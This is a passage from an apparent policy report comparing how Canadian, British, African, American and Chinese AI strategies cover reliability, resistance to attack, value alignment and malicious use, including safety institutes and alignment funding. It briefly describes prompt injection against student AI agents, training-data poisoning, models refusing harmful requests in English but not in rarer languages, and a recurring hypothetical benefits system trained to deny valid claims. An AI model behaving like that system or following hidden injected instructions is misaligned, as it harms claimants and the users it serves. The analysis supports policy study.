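- The government will speed up research on AI tools against fraud, extortion and cyberattacks, together with police and intelligence agencies.

Almost every action begins with the words "Canada will", which makes it hard to tell who is responsible. The safety institute and the Standards Council have clear tasks, but the certificate has no owner, budget or criteria. It could mean that a product passed demanding tests on unusual cases, or just that the seller has a privacy policy.

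### Is the C$50 million new?

The wording suggests that the C$50 million is additional to the same amount the government promised the institute in 2024. The 2024 money was to set up the institute, while the C$50 million is meant "to expand the capabilities" of an institute that was already running.

The rest of the document supports this reading. When the government counts money from an earlier budget, it usually names that budget, as it does for C$1.75 billion in venture capital support and C$159 million for intellectual property. It names no earlier budget for the safety institute's money. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, lists the sum among top-ups to existing programmes. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, also treats it as a new commitment.

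The second sum is therefore probably new money, though the government does not say so outright. If it is, the total promised to the institute since 2024 is C$100 million. The government also gives no period for spending the money, but if it spends it over five years, the institute's average budget will roughly double while the two grants overlap.

Either way, the sum is about 2 per cent of the C$2.3 billion in Riehl's headline. The strategy allocates the same amount to a programme to help artists and other creators use AI, C$130 million to turning the institutes' research into businesses, and C$700 million to computing power for smaller firms. Safety is a minor part of the spending, though the comparison doesn't prove that the institute has too little, because evaluating a model costs much less than building a data centre.

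### Which models, and tested for what?

The strategy contributes to reliability mainly through the institute's evaluations. The government does not specify which models the institute should test or which failures it should look for, and the strategy does not require companies to provide their models or fix the problems the institute finds. Buyers can still learn about a model's failures from a published evaluation, and the publicity can embarrass its developer.

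The third pillar, on the economy and public services, includes a plan to process applications faster with AI while keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions. A caseworker who reads each file could catch some of the mistakes an AI benefits system makes on rare illnesses, but would catch fewer with 200 recommendations to approve in a morning. The government doesn't say how much time a reviewer should have.

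In a passage about culture, the strategy's second pillar promises that AI systems in the federal government "will perform equally well in both official languages". This is the strategy's most concrete promise on performance. The government probably did not write it as a safety commitment, but it is a good one. Models often have less French than English in their training data, so a system that works in English may make more mistakes in French. Anyone with a set of test questions in both languages can check, which makes this promise easier to verify than the strategy's other commitments on reliability.

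### Alignment as an export product

Value alignment is absent from the strategy's first pillar but appears in the fifth, "Scaling Canadian Champions", in a box about Cohere and LawZero. Cohere is a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

LawZero wants to build AI that can oversee the agents that leading companies are releasing. The government describes LawZero's mission as helping to ensure that increasingly capable AI "remains aligned with human interests". This is value alignment in the sense used here, and it goes further than anything in the American Action Plan, but it is the mission of a private organisation. The government's own commitment, on the page before, is to support research on Canadian foundation models (general models that developers adapt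 to many tasks) "built with safety at their core". The government does not say how much it will spend on this or which body will be responsible.

The reasons for this commitment are largely commercial. The government expects that safe-by-design research, if "scaled commercially", could produce world-leading solutions, and it wants safety to distinguish Canadian models from their competitors. Customers might well pay for a model that reliably does what they intend, but they have less reason to pay for one that refuses to cheat claimants on their behalf, because the claimants aren't buying it. A market for safe models would therefore encourage developers to align models with buyers more than with everyone else.

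The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a short public summary, mentions neither LawZero nor alignment, so a researcher who coded only the summary would score the topic 0, while one who coded the full document would score it 1.

### Control of AI by Canadians

Loss of control does not appear in any of the six pillars. The word "control" appears often, but it refers to who owns and governs the technology. The government worries that Canadian data and computing depend on foreign platforms, which another government could restrict or withdraw. This happened within eight days, when American export controls cut Canadians off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

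Carney's launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, has the same emphasis. The risks he names are deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, threats to privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers. He promises to "put Canadians back in control" and warns that AI "could be weaponised against us", by which he means that foreigners could exploit Canada's dependence on them, as they can with payment systems and supply chains.

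The omission is odd because the strategy reports a different fear among Canadians, half of whom regard AI as a threat to humanity. It presents this as evidence of cautious public opinion, and in the same paragraph calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints". AI courses may reassure people who misunderstand the technology, but they are unlikely to reassure someone who has read Bengio, who shares that fear and whose organisation the government praises later in the strategy.

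### Security against AI, but hardly any for AI

AI systems' resistance to attack is almost as absent, although the strategy covers security at length. The first pillar treats AI either as a source of threats, as in the work with frontier companies, or as a tool against them, as in the research on fraud and cyber defence. The strategy does not discuss attackers who poison a model's training data, hide instructions in a document or steal a model.

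The passage closest to addressing attacks on models is in the fourth pillar, on infrastructure, where the government promises to reinforce the secure digital systems it uses, including AI. This may cover such attacks, or it may only mean well-guarded data centres. Running a system in a secure Canadian building would not protect it from instructions hidden in a document it reads, such as a medical letter.

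This gap matters more because the government also wants every post-secondary student to have a "trusted" AI agent. An agent that reads web pages and emails is a natural target for prompt injection, so the plan could expose hundreds of thousands of people to a risk the strategy does not mention. The safety institute may study the problem anyway, since its remit includes technical research, and the 2023 voluntary code shows that officials knew about attacks on AI.

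The strategy covers malicious use more fully than the other three topics. The government addresses sexual deepfakes, election interference, fraud and extortion, and cyberattacks that use advanced AI. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which both the American Action Plan and the Chinese frameworks cover, unless "national security threats" includes them. The sixth pillar also promotes open-source AI for its lower cost and greater independence. The government promises "responsible adoption" but does not discuss the risk that criminals could retrain an open model for their own purposes, which China's standards committee raised in 2025.

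### Dates for jobs, none for safety

On the day of the launch, critics complained mainly about missing detail. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that the opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the document "very short on details". In *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, Ha (2026) found too little on how the government would protect people from harm. In *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, Stan (2026) noted that it lacked concrete timelines for safety regulation. Riehl made a similar point about privacy rules, though Carney had told reporters that more information would follow within weeks.

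None of the actions in the first pillar has a date, and only the grant to the safety institute has a stated amount of funding. Carney's press release sets a five-year period for the whole strategy, including its legislation. The government defends this in the strategy's conclusion by saying that AI moves faster than any strategy can anticipate, so it will keep reviewing the plan. But it did set dates for other goals. By 2031 it aims to have 90,000 jobs and placements for young people, 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption, and a supercomputer, and it has a business adoption target for 2034. Forecasting the labour market five years ahead is surely harder than deciding when to introduce a privacy bill.

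For this reason, the criticism is stronger on safety than on the economy. It is also why it is hard to accept the government's claim that the strategy makes security and safety "paramount", which it made the day after the launch in *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026).

The AI institutes were understandably more positive, since the strategy increases the number of CIFAR research chairs from 130 to nearly 200. McLauchlan quotes Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, who stressed keeping talent in Canada and giving it the resources to do research, which was also the purpose of the 2017 strategy.

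### A change of tone in September

Canadian policy on advanced AI moved quickly after the strategy's launch in June. On 18 September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, held a meeting on AI safety with ministers from like-minded countries. Three days later Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Judging by its title, the Call appears to address a concern that the strategy had left out. When reporters asked about the subject that week, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

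In October, Canada and Britain renewed a 2024 partnership between their safety institutes. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments agree to regularly exchange information on frontier models' abilities, risks and evaluation, using intelligence channels for sensitive findings. They also plan to cooperate on security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Much of this is exploratory, and the statement includes no funding, but it gives the Canadian institute access to British experience in testing.

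These steps are separate from *AI for All*, so they do not change what it covers. But they are a reason to be careful about saying that Canada ignores loss of control.

### Coverage in 2017 and 2026

The 2017 column covers the original programme and CIFAR's four goals. In the 2026 column, the C$50 million counts towards reliability because almost any evaluation of a model tests whether the model works as intended. The safety institute could also spend part of the money on the other three topics, but the strategy does not commit the institute to any of them.

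| Topic | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Not named | Funded: model evaluations by the safety institute. Assigned: testing standards, with no sum given |
| Resistance to attack | Not named | Barely named: secure government systems, including AI |
| Value alignment | Not named; ethical and legal implications listed for study | Named: LawZero's mission, support for models "built with safety at their core"; loss of control not named |
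| Malicious use | Not named | Named: deepfakes, election interference, cyber and national security threats. Partly assigned: work on fraud and cyber defence with police and intelligence agencies |

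## The United Kingdom: a strategy that named misaligned AI

In its 2021 national AI strategy, the British government said it took the risk of misaligned AI seriously. China's and Canada's first plans contained no such statement. But the British strategy included no money for research on the problem. A public fund for alignment research opened only in 2025, under a different governing party and after Britain had set up an institute to test advanced models.

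The UK government published its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021 as a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its three pillars are investment, adoption and governance, and most of its pages are about skills, data, computing and finance. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) says the strategy could be read primarily as a "signalling" document.

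Near the end of the third pillar, the government says that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would bring. In an earlier passage, it is more hesitant, noting that since the 1950s AI's promised breakthroughs have always stayed "about 20 years away" and putting the effects of existing systems first. Even so, it adopts the "firm stance" that government should take general AI seriously and steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction".

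The UK strategy named misaligned AI, which was unusually direct for a national strategy, but it limited the problem to a kind of AI that did not yet exist. The cost-cutting benefits system is also misaligned, and a ministry could have bought a similar one in 2021.

### Assessing the risk, not reducing it

The UK government attached three tasks to its concern about long-term risk:

- The Office for AI, the team then in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks. This included evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
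- Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning", or regular monitoring of what may be coming, to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- Over a year or more, it would work with national security bodies, the defence ministry and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks.

All three are ways of learning about the problem. The passage includes no programme of alignment research, tests of advanced models, duties for developers or budget. The closest it comes to research is a remark that a national research programme's emphasis on AI theory "will support safety". Elsewhere the government lists its main AI investments since 2014, which came to more than £2.3 billion. They include a health laboratory, driverless vehicles and doctoral training, but nothing labelled as alignment.

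Value alignment therefore counts as assigned in 2021, but barely, because the task was just to assess the risk. The 2016 American plan, by contrast, described alignment research but assigned none of it to an agency.

The strategy covers reliability in more practical detail. A government advisory body on data ethics had to publish a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking whether a system works as its seller says. The government would also pilot a hub for technical standards and update its guidance on AI safety for public servants. The strategy mostly refers to other work on resistance to attack, including a forthcoming cyber strategy and a standards document on the security of training data that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had led. It names deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure as malicious uses of AI.

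### An institute, then a plan for growth

ChatGPT came out 14 months after the strategy. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, and in November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls this the world's first publicly backed institute of its kind. Its original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

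The institute gets access to advanced models before release and looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with bringing technical experts into government for less pay than companies offer. They count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help.

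Labour won the July 2024 general election, and the new government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The plan meets both conditions for a national strategy. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote its 50 recommendations, and ministers agreed to take all of them forward. Most concern computing power, data, skills and adoption. On safety, the main recommendation is to keep supporting and expanding the institute's research on testing models and on the foundations of safety.

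### A new name in Munich

A month later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were all malicious uses of AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

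The announcement also had an economic side. Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), called the change a "reset" in its press release and linked it to the plan Clifford had written. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (DSIT, 2025), Kyle said that understanding AI would keep people safe and also make them "the first to benefit" from the wealth it brings.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from people including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original.

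The critics were right that the remit had narrowed on bias. The original remit would have covered a benefits system that refused far more valid claims from one ethnic group than from others, but the new one would cover it only if the fault also threatened security.

The institute continued to work on value alignment after it was renamed, although the new name suggested a retreat. Later in 2025 Kyle, the minister who had chosen the new name, launched the UK government's Alignment Project, a fund run by the institute. It offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science, with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned at the launch that misaligned and highly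 capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

The institute's research agenda uses both vocabularies. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires the fund's projects to address one of two questions. The first, the problem of control, is how to prevent an AI system from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security" even when it may attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, which is value alignment in the sense used here, restricted to dangerous goals.

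Like the military reasons the American Action Plan gives for similar research, the restriction probably has its greatest effect on which systems people study. To get a grant, a researcher who wanted to work on the benefits system would have to present it as a small version of a security threat.

### How much of the money is public?

By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, with more from Microsoft and others, so taxpayers contributed less than the full amount. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. This puts value alignment in the "funded" category, which it did not reach in the American, Chinese or Canadian strategies. About a fifth of the fund comes from OpenAI, whose models the institute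 examines. The money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for those examinations, but it makes the institute more dependent on companies whose cooperation it already needs.

In February, the government promised a second round of grants from the fund. By August, however, the AI Security Institute had posted on the website of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

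### Budget money and no power to say stop

In October 2026 the government announced much larger sums. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute, several times what Canada promised its own institute in June. The Treasury says this money is for testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't set aside a share for alignment. Most of the new money is for protection against malicious use: £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

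The table compares the 2021 strategy with the position at the end of 2026. The 2025 plan left most of the detail to the institute's programmes and the Budget, so the right-hand column includes them even though they are not strategies.

| Topic | 2021 strategy | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Assigned: assurance roadmap, standards hub, guidance for public servants | Funded: model testing and technical standards at the institute |
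| Resistance to attack | Named: security of AI in a separate cyber strategy, standards on training data | Partly funded: the institute's search for vulnerabilities in models |
| Value alignment | Assigned: assessment of long-term risk, with no research programme | Funded: £27 million Alignment Project, partly with company money |
| Malicious use | Named: deepfakes, misinformation, attacks on infrastructure | Funded: biosecurity laboratory, cyber defences, team on criminal misuse |

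Britain has done far more to fund work on these subjects than to legislate on them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator and that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. Companies share models with the institute voluntarily. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. If the institute found that a model had learned a dangerous goal, it could tell the developer and the minister, but neither it nor the minister would have a specific power to keep the model off the market.

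This also makes the institute's position awkward. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, considers the institute's situation delicate as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that its early access to models, which its whole way of working depends on, has been under threat.

On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

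Burnham responded the same day with the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt it in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his four proposed guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to a plain definition of value alignment, though it doesn't specify who "we" are. The other three are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors while using it for science and medicine.

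Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. But he only asked the AI companies to be transparent. The bill he promised to pass covers cybersecurity in essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. The bill had become more urgent the week before, when a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's disability benefits. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the compact will need the United States and China on board.

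### Did the sentence or the models create the institute?

Some of the evidence suggests that the 2021 strategy influenced later policy. It called for the government to assess its own technical expertise, follow progress in AI more closely and work with security bodies on catastrophic risks, and the institute now does much of this. Every government saw ChatGPT at the same time, but Britain, which had already written about misaligned AI, was the first to set up such an institute. The concern also outlasted a change of ruling party, as would be expected if officials had adopted it.

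The dates suggest that new AI models did more than the strategy to bring about the institute. The strategy does not propose an institute, and the government announced the taskforce that became its predecessor 19 months after the strategy but only five months after ChatGPT's release. The later growth followed events even more closely. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the October funding with security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Burnham told members of Parliament that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July. His office cites the speed of recent progress as the reason for the compact and does not mention the 2021 strategy.

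Other countries provide a better test than the British dates alone. The United States named value alignment in 2016 but did not announce a safety institute until November 2023. Canada named none of the four topics in 2017 and had an institute by the end of 2024. Naming a topic in a strategy was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for creating an institute, whereas all of these institutes came within two years after ChatGPT's release.

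The stronger models better explain why Britain acted at all. The 2021 sentence may help explain why it acted first, but so may Google DeepMind's presence in London and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's wish to host a summit. The best evidence would be a record of what the Office for AI did with its assessment task in 2022, because the taskforce had a head start if officials had already worked out what expertise the government lacked.

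## African strategies: development first, near-term risks second

African governments mostly use AI models built on other continents, and more than half have no AI strategy. Kenya's March 2025 strategy was only the 16th from an African country, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, an essay from July 2026, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan examined how African governments talk about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and thirteen countries (they write twelve in the introduction, but list thirteen in the methods section and results table). They read every document in full and graded it by hand, because the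 statements were too few and too varied in length, type and language for computer analysis. They do not report whether they graded separately and compared results, so it is hard to know how far other readers would agree with their grades.

### Proximate and structural risks

Iluobe and Selvan call the near-term risks of existing AI systems "proximate", including disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. They take two examples from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025): altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election.

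The "structural" risks are longer-term and may grow as AI becomes more capable. A few states or companies could gain too much power from AI, democratic accountability and human oversight could weaken, and advanced systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan argue that governments can partly manage proximate risks with ordinary domestic regulation, but that structural risks need international cooperation.

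This division does not match the four safety topics well. Most malicious use is proximate and the misalignment of advanced systems is structural, but reliability has no clear place. For example, a benefits system that wrongly refuses people with rare illnesses is not a case of disinformation or crime. The cost-cutting benefits system doesn't fit either, because it is misaligned but is neither advanced nor a long-term concern. Iluobe and Selvan match their two categories to the MIT list of AI risks but leave out its section on failures of AI systems, which includes both poor robustness and AI pursuing its own goals.

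### The grades for strategies and speeches

All thirteen national strategies got a high grade for their emphasis on development, as did the African Union's. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. The grades for safety vary much more:

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
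| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not graded |
| Uganda | Not graded | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

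The safety grade also counts ethics and governance, so the high grades for Nigeria and Morocco are not evidence that either country has considered misaligned AI.

The essay's text and table also differ on Ethiopia. The table gives Ethiopia's strategy the same safety grade as Kenya's, but in the text Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus much more heavily on adoption. That description fits Ethiopia's speeches, including one in which Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said "Our slumber worries me more than AI". The text also places Nigeria behind Kenya on safety, although the table grades Nigeria's strategy higher. In both cases the text seems to reflect the speeches, so the table is the better guide to the strategies.

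According to Faveri and Bhasin, the national strategies of African Union members agree unusually closely with the Union's Continental AI Strategy of August 2024. The continental strategy proposes faster adoption of AI in public services, farming, education and health. Iluobe and Selvan find that it accepts the need for regulation but treats structural risks as peripheral.

### Nigeria's 25 risks

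Iluobe and Selvan single out Nigeria for having a formal risk assessment framework and explicit risk categories. Both appear in the draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, which Nigeria's communications ministry (FMCIDE) released in August 2024.

Nigeria's draft strategy lists 25 risk factors under four headings: economic, ethical, societal and AI model. The ethical risks include "value alignment risk" and "goal alignment risk", and the list also covers existential risks, an AI arms race and the concentration of power. The draft therefore doesn't fit Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that African strategies seem to give structural risks "no attention at all". Earlier in the essay, they say more cautiously that sustained engagement with these risks is largely absent, which is true of Nigeria.

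The ministry does not define either kind of alignment risk. Its discussion draws heavily on the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey, which may explain why the ministry lists being "unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment) alongside existential risks.

The draft's risk management plan covers six threats to the strategy's own success: too little funding, too few skilled workers, ethical concerns, data breaches, slow adoption by companies, and rapid technological change. It rates only ethical concerns as "extreme", the danger being that bias and privacy violations will make the public distrust AI. The remedies are ethical principles, clear regulation and awareness campaigns, none of which would reveal whether a particular system had learned the wrong goal.

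The draft covers reliability and resistance to attack more clearly. The ministry warns that current systems are brittle, so people can mislead them by varying the input, and that models become less reliable as data changes over time. It proposes an independent AI regulator and a national framework for managing "safety and security risks". But the draft's implementation plan has only four headings, including one for funding, with no text under them.

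Nigeria's National Centre for AI and Robotics (NCAIR) published the final version, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), in September 2025. Its bibliography still includes the consultancies' reports on risk. According to the OECD, the strategy keeps the regulator and the risk framework, which is to cover economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. Buza and Taha (2026) report that it sets priorities for 2025 to 2029, but that Nigeria had no standalone AI law as of August 2026.

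NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) collects achievements, including a 100-megawatt data centre campus and a $7.5 million fund for expanding AI projects. Safety appears in an entry on AI Safety Nigeria, which works through education and community-building.

### Kenya's planned safety institute

Kenya's strategy has more definite plans for safety. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) includes an objective to develop "risk and safety frameworks". The government plans to write local safety standards, apply them through audits and technical regulations, and set up a national AI risk and safety institute. When Segun and colleagues published their study five months later, no African country had such an institute.

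The measure of success for this objective is the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations that Kenya adopts, so the government could do well on it even if nobody follows them. The plan also doesn't specify who will write the standards or carry out the audits.

The Kenyan government wants cybersecurity that protects AI models as well as data. A task force in a proposed national cybersecurity centre would respond to "AI-specific emerging threats", which could mean attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, or both. The strategy's introduction lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as malicious uses of AI. A later section adds phishing and deepfakes. The government also plans to work with global technology companies against misinformation.

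Kenya's strategy leaves value alignment out of both its safety objective and its list of eight public concerns about AI. The government does want AI systems to reflect national values, partly because foreign systems may not suit Kenyan needs, but a system that respects local customs can still pursue the wrong goal.

The strategy also covers dependence on other countries at length, including foreign data centres, export controls on chips, and "data colonialism", the fear that large technology companies will extract Kenyans' data for their own benefit. Iluobe and Selvan list technological dependency among the structural risks that African governments neglect, but this doesn't seem true of Kenya.

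The table uses this report's three degrees of coverage for both countries. Neither government sets aside money for any of the measures in it.

| Topic | Nigeria, 2024 draft | Kenya, 2025 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Named: brittle systems, changing data, planned risk framework | Named: safety standards, audits and an institute, with no body in charge yet |
| Resistance to attack | Named: systems that people can mislead, cybersecurity risks | Assigned: task force in a proposed cybersecurity centre |
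| Value alignment | Named: two alignment risks listed without definitions or remedies | Not named; national values instead |
| Malicious use | Named: misinformation and manipulation | Named: cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, deepfakes |

### Why a safety test may not travel

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that an auditor in Nairobi should not simply accept test results from the American company that built a model, even though doing so could save money. Most evaluators test a model's answers apart from the people, equipment and institutions around it, and assume that a result from one country will hold in another.

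Health care shows the difficulty. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. An AI mistake that a second doctor would catch in a well-staffed hospital may reach the patient in a clinic with one nurse. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

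Ireri and colleagues compare the problem to the global campaign against malaria that began in 1955. It eliminated the disease in many regions, mainly through sustained spraying, but failed in much of Africa, where weaker public health systems and far greater exposure made the same disease more deadly.

Ireri and colleagues also object to how AI companies define a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output but more than 150 per cent of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya long before it met that definition. They propose a threshold of 5 per cent of a country's GDP instead, which would be about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa. They admit that the percentage is debatable, but a relative threshold suits small economies better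 than a fixed sum.

More surprisingly, Ireri and colleagues conclude that misalignment takes no special form in Africa. Developers everywhere train models with the same methods and similar designs, so a model that exploits a badly written objective in London will also exploit it in Lagos. African data differ from Western data, but they think this is more likely to expose a hidden fault than to create a new kind. For example, a model might have learned to refuse dangerous requests in English but not in a language that was rare in its training data. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test it. If they are right, tests designed for African conditions could also find alignment failures that developers elsewhere have missed.

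### Who designs the tests

Such tests are expensive. Ireri and colleagues estimate that even refurbished hardware for running the largest open models costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000. They suggest using small models for routine checks, saving the expensive ones for difficult cases, and sharing computing power between institutions. They also want African governments to put detailed evaluation requirements into their strategies and laws. Such requirements would fit naturally into Kenya's planned audits, but the country's strategy does not describe what auditors should test.

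African researchers already take part in safety testing, but others usually decide how it is done. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three multilingual testing projects and finds that Africans did much of the language work but had little control over the tools. In one joint exercise by national safety institutes, Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore supplied the testing instruments. The exercise found failures specific to Kiswahili, such as models that gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions. Only one of the three projects included risks that Africans had defined, through Kenya's tasks on fraud and phishing.

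For the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which the mobile industry association GSMA supported, 320 participants from an online data science community submitted more than 42,000 attacks on language models, many of them in African languages or a mixture of languages. Of these, 4,216 passed checks and became reusable tests. A government could use them to check how well a chatbot resists attacks before putting it in a public office, which would be much cheaper than developing new tests.

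### Local harms first?

Many African researchers would question whether their governments should worry about misaligned superintelligence at all. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a June 2025 seminar at the University of Cape Town that focused on whose safety is at stake in Africa rather than on killer robots and existential threats.

African governments have good reason to put local harms first. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, according to a figure that Iluobe and Selvan cite. Kenya's government cannot change how an American company trains its models, but it can prosecute fraud, protect an election and decide which chatbot a clinic may use. A ministry with no researchers or computers to spare could do little alignment research, even if it promised to.

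Local harms can also be deadly. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* describes a report in which an international scientific panel on AI found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. This is a reliability failure, so a government that starts with local harms still has technical safety work to do.

The case for leaving alignment out altogether is weaker. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect the risks of advanced AI to hit Africa disproportionately hard, and they want the region to have its own experts. A country that only buys models still has to judge their makers' claims, which requires people who understand how models fail.

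Kenya also wants to become a regional hub for AI development rather than remain only a buyer, and it measures its success partly by the number of foundation models built locally. Developers will have to choose the objectives of those models, as they do for much simpler systems. A contractor in Nairobi could train a benefits system to keep spending low as easily as one in London. Kenya could use its planned safety audits to require contractors to disclose what they trained a system to do and to check who loses out as a result.

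## Gaps that the American, Chinese and Canadian plans share

Value alignment is also the weakest topic in the American, Chinese and Canadian plans. A country with few AI researchers could reasonably leave the topic to others, but these three countries have many. In the table, each arrow runs from a country's first plan (2016 for the United States, 2017 for the other two) to its 2025–2026 documents.

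| Topic | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Named → assigned | Named → named | Not named → funded |
| Resistance to attack | Named → assigned | Named → named | Not named → barely named |
| Value alignment | Named → not named | Not named → not named | Not named → named |
| Malicious use | Barely named → assigned | Barely named → named | Not named → named, partly assigned |

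The first plans clearly named a topic in five of the twelve cases, but never gave any body a definite task or money to work on one. The current documents name a topic in nine cases, and in four of those a government has also assigned a definite task or money. Canada accounts for most of the new mentions and the United States for most of the new tasks.

Reliability is the best covered, but it is also the easiest topic to score on, because almost any test of a model counts.

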